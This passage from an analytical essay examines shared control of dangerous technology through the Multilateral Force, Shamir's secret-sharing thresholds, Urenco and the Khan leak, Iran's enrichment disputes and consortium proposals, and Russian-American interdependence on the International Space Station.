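Johnson had assumed he was continuing a policy Kennedy firmly supported, although Kennedy had had reservations. After the talks with Wilson, Johnson stopped pushing. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), dated 17 December, the White House told American officials not to press for a binding agreement in any forum without Johnson's specific instructions. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), the policy lost support on both sides of the Atlantic when Britain refused in 1964 to join a treaty between the United States and West Germany,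 and it was quietly abandoned in 1965. The *Ricketts* was still at sea with its mixed crew for much of that time.

Britain's refusal to join explains when the plan failed better than why it failed. The force did not depend on Britain for any essential hardware, since the missiles were American, and the Germans were willing to take part. But without Britain or France, it would have looked like a German-American project, which would have alarmed the Soviet Union the most and done little for European unity.

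Interest in a nonproliferation agreement was also growing, and the Multilateral Force made it much harder to get the Soviet support that such an agreement needed. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson* (1964) shows that by December, Johnson and Wilson's advisers were discussing the test, a nonproliferation agreement and the Atlantic force in the same meeting.

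The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. The United States took this to include multinational bodies, so a jointly owned fleet like the one proposed in 1963 would now break the treaty. It also told its allies that existing arrangements could continue. It argued that basing American bombs in Europe transferred neither the weapons nor control over them unless NATO decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. Critics of nuclear sharing have disputed that reading ever since. Russia used a similar argument in 2023, when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus but keep control of them.

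So the treaty allowed countries to share the power to prevent use but ruled out joint ownership. The alliance turned to consultation instead and set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966.

### Keys that need some partners but not all

The Multilateral Force would have given every partner a veto, whereas a threshold rule needs only *k* of *n* partners to agree. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to build such a rule into a code.

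Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To share a code, a dealer picks a random polynomial of that degree whose value at zero is the code, then gives each partner a different point on the curve. Any *k* partners can reconstruct the curve and read off the code.

For example, suppose the code is 42 and any three of five partners should be able to recover it. The dealer picks the parabola

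*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 2*x*²

and gives partners 1 to 5 the values 49, 60, 75, 94 and 117. The first three can combine theirs as 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Partners 2, 4 and 5 need different multipliers but get the same answer: (10/3) × 60 − 5 × 94 + (8/3) × 117 = 42.

Two partners cannot identify the curve, because many parabolas pass through any two points. In this simplified version, though, partners 1 and 2 can work out that the code equals 38 plus twice the last coefficient, so it must be even if the coefficients are whole numbers. Shamir's scheme removes such hints by using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve. Every possible code is then equally likely to anyone with fewer than *k* shares.

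The secret could be the code for a weapon or, in principle, the key to an AI model's encrypted weights. But the dealer, who splits the secret into shares, knows it from the start, and once the partners pool their shares, anyone who sees the reconstructed secret can use it again without them. The partners need either a device they all trust to combine the shares and then erase the result, or a new code each time. Later cryptographic methods let partners approve a single action without reconstructing the secret.

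Raising *k*, the number of partners who must agree, lowers the risk that they act when they should not but raises the risk that they cannot act when they should. Suppose six of nine partners must agree, and each independently agrees to a justified action with probability 0.8. The partners would then be able to act about 91% of the time. If each would agree to a reckless action with probability 0.2, the chance of reaching six agreements is about 0.3%.

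| Votes needed out of nine | Refusals that block | Chance of approving a justified action | Chance of approving a reckless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 2 | 44% | 0.002% |
| 9 | 1 | 13% | 0.00005% |

A six-of-nine rule looks like a very good compromise here because it rarely blocks a justified action and almost never approves a reckless one. Unanimity, the rule planned for the Multilateral Force, would usually leave the partners unable to act.

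These figures depend heavily on the assumption that partners decide independently, but allies share intelligence, read the same news and put pressure on each other. Suppose the nine partners form three blocs of three, each voting as a unit. Getting six votes then takes two blocs. The chance of approving a justified action barely changes, at 90%, but the chance of approving a reckless one rises from 0.3% to 10%. If six partners always follow the same leader, the chance of approving a reckless action is 20%, the same as if the leader held the only key.

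The assumption also hides differences in what partners have at stake. A country under attack may be almost certain to agree, while a distant one that fears retaliation may be almost certain to refuse. An average of 0.8 is a poor guide to what either would do. Partners choosing a threshold should therefore count the groups likely to decide separately, which may be far fewer than the number of countries.

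### What the holder of the hardware can still do

Changing how many keyholders must agree does not change who has the weapon. Shamir's scheme protects a number, and a permissive action link keeps the bomb's own firing system from working without that number. A government that seizes the bomb can try to bypass the lock, or take the bomb apart and use its fissile material in a weapon of its own design. Wiesner suggested making the weapon destroy itself if anyone tampered with it. The government would then have no working bomb, but the uranium or plutonium would still be on its territory.

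How long a lock delays a thief depends on who the thief is. Rebel officers, like the colonels Holifield feared in 1960, might never get past a good one. A host government with weapons scientists and its own laboratories would have a much better chance, and it could keep working for months after it had broken the agreement and expelled its partners.

The delay is useful only if the other partners can act before it ends. Holifield's committee recommended that American custodians always have their own vehicles for removing warheads in an emergency and their own means of destroying them, so that they would not have to ask the host for either.

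## Co-owning a plant while guarding its secrets: uranium enrichment

A government that seizes a shared enrichment plant gains a supply of bomb material, rather than the one bomb it would gain by seizing a shared bomb. If its engineers know how to build the enrichment machines, it can also replace the plant after others destroy it. Partners in an enrichment plant therefore have to decide who may learn how the machines work, as well as who owns the plant and where it is built.

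### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pass it through many in turn. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

The table shows how much of a head start enriched fuel gives a bomb-maker. It assumes that 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium is enough for one bomb, as does *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Engineers express both the mass of uranium and separative work in kilograms or tonnes.

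| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 5,600 kg | 4,900 kg |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 680 kg | 1,250 kg |
| Research reactor fuel, 20% | 130 kg | 250 kg |
| Uranium at 60% | 44 kg | 56 kg |

(The calculation assumes that the leftover uranium still contains 0.3%, 0.7%, 4% and 20% uranium-235 respectively.)

The Treaty of Almelo, Urenco's founding agreement, mentions an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year for the whole partnership. Plants with that combined capacity could in principle make enough material for one bomb in five days from natural uranium, or in little more than a day from reactor fuel. In practice operators would need longer, because they would have to reconnect machines arranged for low enrichment, and their government would still need a weapon to put the uranium in. Even so, the warning time could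 be much shorter than the year the consultants of 1946 had counted on.

### Three equal partners

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had all made progress with centrifuges by 1970, so each brought knowledge to Urenco as well as money. The treaty, as the UK government published it, entitles each partner to an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies. All its decisions must be unanimous, so each partner has a veto. In Intelsat's early years, by contrast, only the United States could block a decision alone.

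The vetoes cover the decisions most likely to spread the technology. The committee must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of information, licences or equipment to a country outside the partnership. It also rules on secrecy and inspection, and the companies must carry out its directives. A partner can therefore stop the other two from exporting jointly developed centrifuges, but it cannot make them agree to a sale it wants.

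The three governments also accepted two duties on peaceful use. They must ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps any state without nuclear weapons to get them, including West Germany and the Netherlands. They must also ensure that the joint companies never make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, so Britain may not use them to supply its arsenal.

A partner is also a customer with some security of supply. The companies must do their best to meet orders from the three countries, even if this means building new capacity. They are bound to do so if the customer's government or firms provide whatever money is missing. A partner may leave after ten years, with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection stay in force until the governments agree on how to continue them.

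Urenco's early production plants were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, according to a document in the archive of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research centre on nuclear energy. West Germany did not get a commercial plant until 1985, at Gronau. For years, West Germany, the partner whose nuclear ambitions most worried Moscow, had an equal vote and access to the technology, but its partners had custody of the plants.

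### How the design reached Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan. The firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work in 1975, and at the end of that year he left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and their parts suppliers.

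Pakistan built its enrichment programme largely on what Khan brought, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. A conviction could not have recovered the designs, and the same would be true of copied AI model weights.

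The Joint Committee's vetoes could not stop Khan because he did not apply for a transfer. The partners had agreed on common secrecy rules, but each government applied them to firms and employees on its own territory. In such an arrangement, the safety of everyone's secrets depends largely on the least careful partner. Suppose that over ten years two partners each have a 1% chance of leaking a design and the third has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 12%. If the two careful partners eliminated their risk, the total would still be 10%. Halving the third partner's risk instead would lower the total to about 7%.

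Joint control explains only part of the loss, because a purely Dutch programme might have hired the same subcontractor and lost its own designs in the same way. But the partners had pooled their work, so a lapse in Amsterdam exposed German technology too. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch authorities had let Khan go in the 1970s at the request of the CIA, which wanted to watch him. If he was right, better vetting would have solved only part of the problem, because officials already suspected Khan and chose to leave him free.

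### Machines that the host may not open

Urenco's governments later let other countries use their centrifuges. The Treaty of Washington (in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington*, 2012) created a framework for a joint venture in the United States using the European process. Under the Treaty of Cardiff (published by the UK government), the French company Areva could enrich uranium with Urenco's process, and the two companies set up a joint venture to develop centrifuges.

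Such arrangements rely on what the industry calls a black box. The supplier builds the centrifuges in its own factories, delivers them as finished units, and keeps the drawings and manufacturing methods. The host supplies the site, the electricity and the uranium. The host's staff may run the plant and monitor the flow of gas, but may not open a machine or learn how to make one. In a stricter version, the supplier's staff also run the machines.

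A black box makes centrifuges harder to copy but does much less to stop the host from seizing them. Sealed centrifuges still enrich uranium after the host has expelled the foreign staff, and good ones can run for years with little maintenance, so withholding spare parts would work slowly. The host could also take some of the machines apart once it no longer cared about breaking the agreement. The black box therefore protects the supplier only while the host has more to gain from keeping the agreement than from taking the machines.

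The United States may test the stricter version in Saudi Arabia. Documents that the Trump administration sent to Congress in August 2026 confirm that U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation could include enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. A two-year study would first examine whether a plant made commercial sense. If it did, Nuclear Engineering International expects an American consortium to own, guard and manage the centrifuges on Saudi soil.

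The black box is still only a plan. FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that the agreement contains no such terms and that the two governments would probably negotiate them separately, if at all. The study could lead to enrichment of up to 5%, and a later one would consider 20%. According to NucNet, Trump has said that the deal does not allow enrichment. That may be true for now, since nothing can start before the study, but an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that the enrichment option has been integral to the deal.

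### Eurodif: owning a share of someone else's plant

Eurodif avoided the problem of leaks between partners by leaving the technology with France. The French ran the plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, while the other shareholders paid for part of it and bought some of the output. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that France had already mastered for its weapons programme.

Iran joined Eurodif in the mid-1970s, when the Shah was planning many power reactors. It bought its indirect 10% stake, lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant and acquired a right to buy a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the reactor programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. When Iran became interested in nuclear power again and wanted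 its uranium, France refused to deliver any.

The dispute ended in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its shares but gave up its claim to uranium. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that a share in a foreign plant does not guarantee fuel, and so have argued that Iran must enrich uranium itself.

The Iranian account leaves out that Tehran broke off the arrangement first, when it had no working power reactor to fuel. That gave France some reason to consider the contract over. But Iran is right about the main lesson, that even a contract for uranium is of little use if the host government won't let the uranium leave the country. Iran's stake gave it no way around a French refusal. Iran was in much the same position as Britain when Congress cut off American nuclear information in 1946.

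Urenco's partners were better protected than Iran because each had a veto and knew how to build centrifuges. They also expected to stay allies. Iran's case combined a revolution, a war with Iraq, which France armed, and a bitter financial quarrel, so it is an unusually hard test of a supply contract. It is still the relevant test, because a country that expects to fall out with its supplier has little use for a guarantee that works only between allies.

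France later moved closer to the position of Eurodif's other shareholders when Areva replaced the diffusion plant with one that uses Urenco's centrifuges. The new plant uses much less electricity, but it left French enrichment dependent on a process developed abroad. France could accept this dependence more easily than Iran could, because France already had nuclear weapons and Areva owned half of the company that made the centrifuges.

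### What the IAEA's expert group proposed

By the early 2000s Khan's sales had shown that centrifuge technology could spread without any government's approval. The IAEA group that reported in 2005 was responding to fears that enrichment would become the weak point of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because any member could lawfully build a plant and then leave the treaty. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) notes that the debate attracted both the leading nuclear powers, which wanted fewer countries to have the technology, and non-nuclear states that hoped nuclear weapons would be abolished.

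The IAEA group listed five approaches, from the least change to the most:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and open arrangements among suppliers, backed by their governments.
2. Create international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as guarantor or as manager of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to turn existing national plants into multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new multinational plants, especially regional ones, with joint ownership, rights to the output or shared management.
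5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements and a larger role for the IAEA.

The first two approaches leave the technology with its current holders and are meant to make them more reliable. The third and fourth would create joint control, but the partners would still have to choose between Urenco's way of sharing knowledge and Eurodif's. All the approaches were voluntary, so a country that already had its own enrichment programme could decline.

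Governments have mostly preferred arrangements that keep the technology where it is. The IAEA now owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a member state can buy if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply. Russia set up an enrichment centre at Angarsk in which other states can buy shares. Like Eurodif's foreign shareholders, these states get access to the enriched uranium but not the technology.

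### The consortium proposed for Iran

In the spring of 2025 the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. A regional consortium looked like a way for both to claim success, because Iran could say it still took part in enrichment and the United States could say Iran no longer had a national enrichment programme.

Iran proposed a uranium enrichment partnership with Arab states in May. Iran International, citing the New York Times, reported that Iran would enrich uranium to low levels and export it to its partners for civilian use, with foreign overseers on site and no end date to the agreement. Tehran saw this as a concession because its neighbours would gain access to Iranian technology, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025). The plan would also have given Gulf governments a reason to defend Iranian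 enrichment.

The United States at first denied discussing a joint venture, the Arms Control Association reported, but then proposed its own version at the end of May. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) reports that this version came from an Omani suggestion and that the United States wanted the plant outside Iran. The written offer left the location unclear. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) lists Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and perhaps Turkey as possible members alongside the United States and Iran.

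The offer also covered the years before a joint plant could open. According to *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025), Iran could continue low-level enrichment at first, but would have to stop once it began to benefit from new reactors and the consortium's plants. Iran would have had to give up its own capability in exchange for a share in plants controlled partly by others, which was close to what had gone wrong with Eurodif.

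*Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) describes several compromises that other people suggested, including a plan promoted by the former Iranian negotiator Hossein Mousavian.

| Version | Where the plant would be | Who would run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian proposal | Iran | Iran, with foreign overseers | Iran could expel its partners |
| American preference | Outside Iran | The consortium | The host could cut Iran off |
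| Island plan | An island in the Persian Gulf | The consortium | If Iran controlled the island, it could still seize the plant |
| Oman plan | Oman | Iranians, under IAEA supervision | Iran would still know how to build a secret plant at home |

The Oman plan reverses the usual black box. Iranian operators would understand the machines, while Oman would have custody of them. Iran would have to invade Oman to seize the plant, and Oman would struggle to run it after expelling the Iranians. In Mousavian's version, Saudi Arabia would also have processed the ore and stored the enriched uranium, so no partner would have had everything it needed in one place.

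No version of the joint plant could take away what Iranian engineers already knew. A black box is useful against a country that does not yet know how to make centrifuges, but Iran had been making them for decades, starting with designs from Khan's network. A joint plant would therefore also have required inspections in the rest of the country. It might also have spread the technology to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates unless Iran or the United States withheld it, in which case the Gulf partners would have owned shares in the plant without access to its technology.

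Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American offer on 4 June 2025, saying that an end to enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question". An Iranian official had told Axios the day before that a consortium might be acceptable on Iranian territory. Negotiators never found out whether the two positions left room for a deal. Israel attacked Iran later that month, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the talks collapsed (OPB, *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks*, 2026).

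Iran again proposed a regional consortium when talks resumed in early February 2026, according to Israel Hayom (2026). The offer seems to have changed by the last meeting, on 26 February. The Arms Control Association had not seen the text, but officials described a pause of several years followed by a national programme enriching up to 20%, with wide access for inspectors. The association's account mentions no consortium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the meeting.

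The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 left enrichment to a final agreement, due within 60 days unless both sides extended the talks. The memorandum's text names no joint plant (reproduced in Farooq, 2026, *Shehbaz Sharif signs historic US–Iran MoU mediator*). No final agreement followed, and by autumn Qatar was trying to restore a ceasefire. In November, a draft from Qatari and Pakistani mediators would have let Iran enrich to 3.67% at its own sites under IAEA inspection, according to Kommersant's *Вашингтону и Тегерану готовят очную ставку*. That would be national ownership with inspection, the arrangement the consortium was meant to replace.

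The political basis for a joint plant had also weakened. Iran had struck targets in Gulf countries during the war, and Trump claimed in November that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Qatar and others wanted the American blockade of Iran to continue, according to The Tribune's *Iran cannot have a Nuclear Weapon*. On 5 December Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that "some sort of dialogue" with Gulf states had begun, Anews' *Iran’s Araghchi says some form of dialogue has begun with Gulf states* (2026) reported. He was talking about regional security and gave few details. At the start of December 2026 there was still no final agreement or consortium.

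### A store of fuel instead of the technology

A calculation shows why it is hard to protect partners against both leaks and cut-offs. Suppose a country needs *b* years to build its own enrichment plant and has stored enough fuel for *s* years. If its supplier cuts it off, it will be short of fuel for *b* − *s* years.

Suppose *b* is 15 years for a country that has never seen the technology and 5 years for one that has shared it, and that each has five years of fuel. The first country would face a ten-year shortage and the second none. But *b* is also roughly how long other states would have before the country could enrich uranium for a bomb, so sharing the technology shortens both the shortage and the warning time by ten years.

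A larger store of fuel would avoid this. With 15 years' supply, the country without the technology could also outlast a cut-off, and the others would keep their 15 years of warning. The fuel is safest as finished reactor assemblies, because a bomb-maker would first have to turn the uranium back into gas. Buying and storing 15 years' fuel for a large reactor fleet would be very expensive, but a fuel bank or a few years' reserve would reduce the problem at lower cost.

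Iran had such a reserve for its research reactor in Tehran. The Arms Control Association puts it at 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, already in fuel assemblies and enough to run the reactor for seven or eight years. The association suggests that Iran may have kept so much partly because it had struggled to buy fuel in the past. The reserve was about a third of the amount needed for one bomb, by the calculation above, and IAEA inspectors had recorded it.

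Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, nevertheless told reporters in March 2026 that the reserve showed Iran was stockpiling uranium for weapons. He had offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors and took Iran's refusal as a sign that it only wanted to enrich. Iran had more obvious reasons to refuse. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement and had bombed Iran during talks the previous year, and Congress could have blocked the fuel deliveries.

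## Dividing the work so that no partner can run it alone: the space station

France could withhold Iran's uranium and keep the Eurodif plant running, because Iran supplied nothing that the plant needed. Partners can avoid this problem if each provides a part that the others cannot easily replace. A partner that leaves or expels another then loses the working project it wanted to keep.

The International Space Station is the longest test of this idea between rivals. Russian engines keep it in orbit, while American equipment supplies most of its electricity and holds it steady. According to NASA (2026), people have lived aboard continuously for more than 26 years, including during Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

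### What the partners signed

Fifteen governments signed the station's founding agreement in Washington in January 1998. The Dutch official gazette prints the English text (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, 1998). The agreement treats the European governments as one partner, alongside the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada.

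Each partner owns the modules it supplies to the station and has jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals aboard. Nobody owns the whole station, and there is no joint company like Urenco. A partner gains the right to use the station and help manage it by supplying hardware.

The United States leads and coordinates the programme, makes sure the parts work together and sets the overall safety requirements. The partners aim to make joint decisions by consensus, and NASA's separate memoranda with the other space agencies set out what happens if they cannot agree. Weighted voting suited Intelsat, where one committee ran a single network. It would achieve less on the station, because the other partners could not fire Russia's engines by outvoting it.

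The agreement offers few legal remedies against a partner that fails to meet its commitments. Partners waive most claims for damage against each other, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if those involved agree. Each partner's financial obligations also depend on its government making the money available.

Partners try to settle costs by barter. Europe and Japan each keep 51% of the use of their own laboratories, and most of the rest goes to the United States in return for electricity and other services. Europe also built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for NASA launching its laboratory. Barter ties partners to the project more tightly than cash does because a module in orbit is of little use anywhere else.

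The agreement also limits how much partners learn from each other. They normally share the data needed to connect modules and keep them safe. But they can restrict how others use detailed design data, and national export laws can block a transfer. An engineer can therefore learn how to attach something to a Russian module without learning how to build the module.

A state may leave with one year's notice. Canada, which supplied the robotic arm, also agreed that if it leaves, it will give the United States whatever hardware, drawings, software and spares the Americans request, in return for compensation. Russia's engines are at least as important, but it has no such duty, probably because it was in a much stronger bargaining position than Canada.

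*A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) explains that the partners wanted an agreement between governments partly because each faced costs of several billion dollars over many years. But the first crew moved into the station in November 2000, before the agreement was in force between the United States and Russia. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, that happened in March 2001. Until then the partners relied on an interim arrangement.

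### Engines from one side, power from the other

The station flies about 400 kilometres up, where traces of air slow it down. If it sinks two kilometres a month, it must gain about 1.1 metres per second to climb back. For a station of 420 tonnes and engines with an exhaust speed of three kilometres per second, this takes about 154 kilograms of fuel a month (420,000 × 1.1 ÷ 3,000), or nearly two tonnes a year. The actual amount varies with solar activity, which expands the upper atmosphere. Steering and avoiding debris take additional fuel.

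Russia does most of the work of raising the station's orbit, using the engines of its Zvezda module and of the Progress cargo ships that dock with the station. The 1998 agreement assigned this job to Russia and Europe but not to the United States. Europe launched its last cargo ship capable of doing it in 2014.

The United States supplies four gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels that keep the station pointing the right way. When air drag or the uneven pull of gravity starts to turn the station, the gyroscopes tilt and absorb the turning force without using fuel. When they reach their limit, thrusters, usually Russian ones, have to steady the station while the gyroscopes reset. American solar panels provide most of the electricity, including some of what the Russian modules use.

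| What the station needs | Main supplier | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit | Russia | American cargo ships, for part of the work |
| Steering without fuel | United States | Russian thrusters, which use up fuel |
| Electricity | United States | Russian solar panels, for some Russian modules |
| Crew transport | United States and Russia | Each other's spacecraft |
| Robotic arm | Canada | Spacewalks, for some jobs |

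Each half of the station also needs crew who know how to run it. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that at least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to operate the station.

### Why the United States brought Russia in

The United States invited its allies to join a space station in 1984. By 1993 it had spent about $11 billion without launching any part of the station, and that June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. Russia had long experience of running stations but could not afford a successor to Mir, its station in orbit. In December 1993 the existing partners invited Russia to join, and it accepted eleven days later.

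The US government also worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to countries that wanted missiles. In 1992 it had imposed sanctions over a Russian deal to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia agreed in July 1993 to withhold the technology and follow international limits on missile exports, which allowed the station partnership to go ahead. NASA then paid Russia about $400 million for joint work that included flights to Mir.

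The financial case for Russian participation was weak. NASA expected it to save about $2 billion, but Congress's auditors calculated in 1994 that it would also add about $1.8 billion in costs.

The results for missile technology were mixed. The money probably kept some engineers in civilian work, though nobody can say how many would otherwise have gone abroad. Russian organisations still helped Iran with missiles, and in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station until the president could certify that Russia was preventing such transfers. Five years later Congress weakened this pressure on Russia by relaxing the rule, because NASA depended on Russia for seats on its Soyuz capsules.

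### A late module and the search for backups

Russia launched Zvezda in July 2000, more than two years late, mainly because the government had not paid its builders on time. The module contained the first crew's living quarters, life support and the engines, so nobody could live on the station without it. Two earlier modules orbited without a resident crew for nearly two years, and NASA had to send astronauts to maintain them. NASA was spending more than $2 billion a year on the station, much of which it would have spent without the delay. In 1998 it also paid Russia $60 million for storage space and crew time, largely to help it finish the module.

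Mutual dependence had not prevented this failure. Russia wanted the station too, but its government was nearly bankrupt, and a partner that cannot pay will fail to meet its commitments however much it stands to lose.

NASA therefore prepared substitutes. The US Naval Research Laboratory converted a rocket stage from a military programme into an Interim Control Module, which could have steered the station and raised its orbit for a limited time. It went into storage after Zvezda arrived safely. NASA also planned a permanent American propulsion module but cancelled it in 2001, when the station was far over budget. The same cuts ended work on an American crew lifeboat and on the habitation module that the United States had promised in the 1998 agreement, so American astronauts remained more dependent on Russian living quarters and Soyuz capsules than NASA had planned.

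The better the American backup, the less the United States has to gain from breaking with Russia before it does better alone. Suppose the working station is worth 10 a year to the United States, and Russia has a 20% chance each year of failing to do its part. If the backup can preserve a share *h* of the station's value, the partnership is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10*h*, or 8 + 2*h*, a year on average. If the United States breaks with Russia, it gets 10*h* plus any political or financial gain from the break. It does better alone when that gain exceeds 8 − 8*h*.

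| Share of value the backup preserves | Average yearly value of the partnership | Gain that would justify a break |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | More than 8 |
| Half | 9 | More than 4 |
| 90% | 9.8 | More than 0.8 |

(The numbers are illustrative and leave out the cost of the backup.)

The backup protects its owner if a partner fails, but it also makes the owner's promise to stay in the partnership less reliable. A partner without a backup still loses as much as before if the partnership ends, so it may have to accept worse terms.

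The opposite happened with crew transport. After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, only Russia's Soyuz could carry people to the station. The price NASA paid for a seat rose from a little over $20 million in the mid-2000s to about $90 million by 2020. Russia could charge a great deal to keep the partnership going, even though it did not want to end it. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule ended that monopoly in 2020.

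NASA still has few alternatives to Soyuz for carrying astronauts. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) reports that SpaceX has indicated it will phase out Dragon, while Boeing's troubled Starliner capsule is not due to carry astronauts again until 2028. If Dragon retired before Starliner was ready, NASA would depend on Soyuz again.

### Threats to leave

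After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister whom the United States had sanctioned, suggested that American astronauts could get to orbit by trampoline. He then said Russia would refuse an American request to use the station beyond 2020, but in 2015 Russia agreed to continue until 2024.

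Much the same happened after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if the West blocked cooperation. That July his successor told President Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". The following year the Russian government approved operations until 2028, according to TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030* (2026).

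Both of Russia's threats to leave applied to the years after its existing commitment ended, so it gave up nothing by making them. Russia never gave the one year's notice that would have begun a withdrawal.

In 2022 NASA and Roscosmos also agreed to exchange seats without payment. An American flies on each Soyuz and a Russian on Crew Dragon, so that both nationalities are aboard even if one type of spacecraft cannot fly. Unlike an American propulsion module, this backup makes each side more dependent on the other, because it relies on the other's spacecraft. That December a Soyuz lost its coolant while docked at the station, and NASA arranged for Frank Rubio, an American who had arrived on it, to return in a Dragon if the crew had to evacuate.

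Other space projects with Russia broke down after the invasion. Russia stopped launching Soyuz rockets from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana within days, and the European Space Agency (ESA) suspended a joint Mars mission in March 2022. ESA depended on Russia for the rover's rocket and lander, but it still broke off and postponed the launch by years. Dependence may have mattered more on the station because it already had a crew aboard and could have become a hazard to people on the ground. Russia also had no other station to send its cosmonauts to.

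### The plan as it stands in December 2026

In July 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, met Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, at Russia's launch site in Kazakhstan, and Russia finally accepted the other partners' date of 2030. The two also agreed to continue the seat exchanges. Lenta.ru (2026) reported that NASA confirmed the extension in November. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), a spokesman told TASS that the exchanges were meant to keep people aboard at all times for urgent repairs and spacewalks.

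NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about air leaks in a Russian transfer tunnel. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during a dispute over how to patch one leak, NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation. Five of the seven crew members took shelter in the Dragon capsule while two Russians got ready for major repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead, and the problem remains.

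The 1998 agreement allows such a dispute because the United States sets overall safety requirements, while Russia maintains its own modules and has jurisdiction over them. NASA can move its astronauts out of danger, but it cannot repair the tunnel without Russian cooperation and cannot replace it at all.

Routine work continues despite the war. A Progress ship launched on 24 November delivered about 2.5 tonnes of supplies, including fuel for the station. Defence24's *Mystery surrounds the Russian mission* (2026) reports that NASA would not confirm the launch date beforehand and referred journalists to Roscosmos, which also said little. The article suggests wartime secrecy as a reason.

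The station also needs engines to come down safely, because it is large enough for pieces to reach the ground. NASA first planned to use Russian cargo ships for this. In June 2024 it instead gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for an American deorbit vehicle, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million* (2026). iXBT (2026) reports that NASA expects SpaceX to finish the vehicle in the second half of 2028 and launch it in mid-2029, with the descent at the end of 2030. American cargo ships have also raised the station's orbit, Cygnus in 2022 and Dragon in 2024. These steps make NASA less dependent on Russia, though none yet replaces everything that Zvezda and the Progress ships do.

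The end date could still change. *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would keep the station running until 2032. But Congress cannot commit Russia to the two extra years. NASA would need either Russia's consent or enough American equipment to run the station without Russia.
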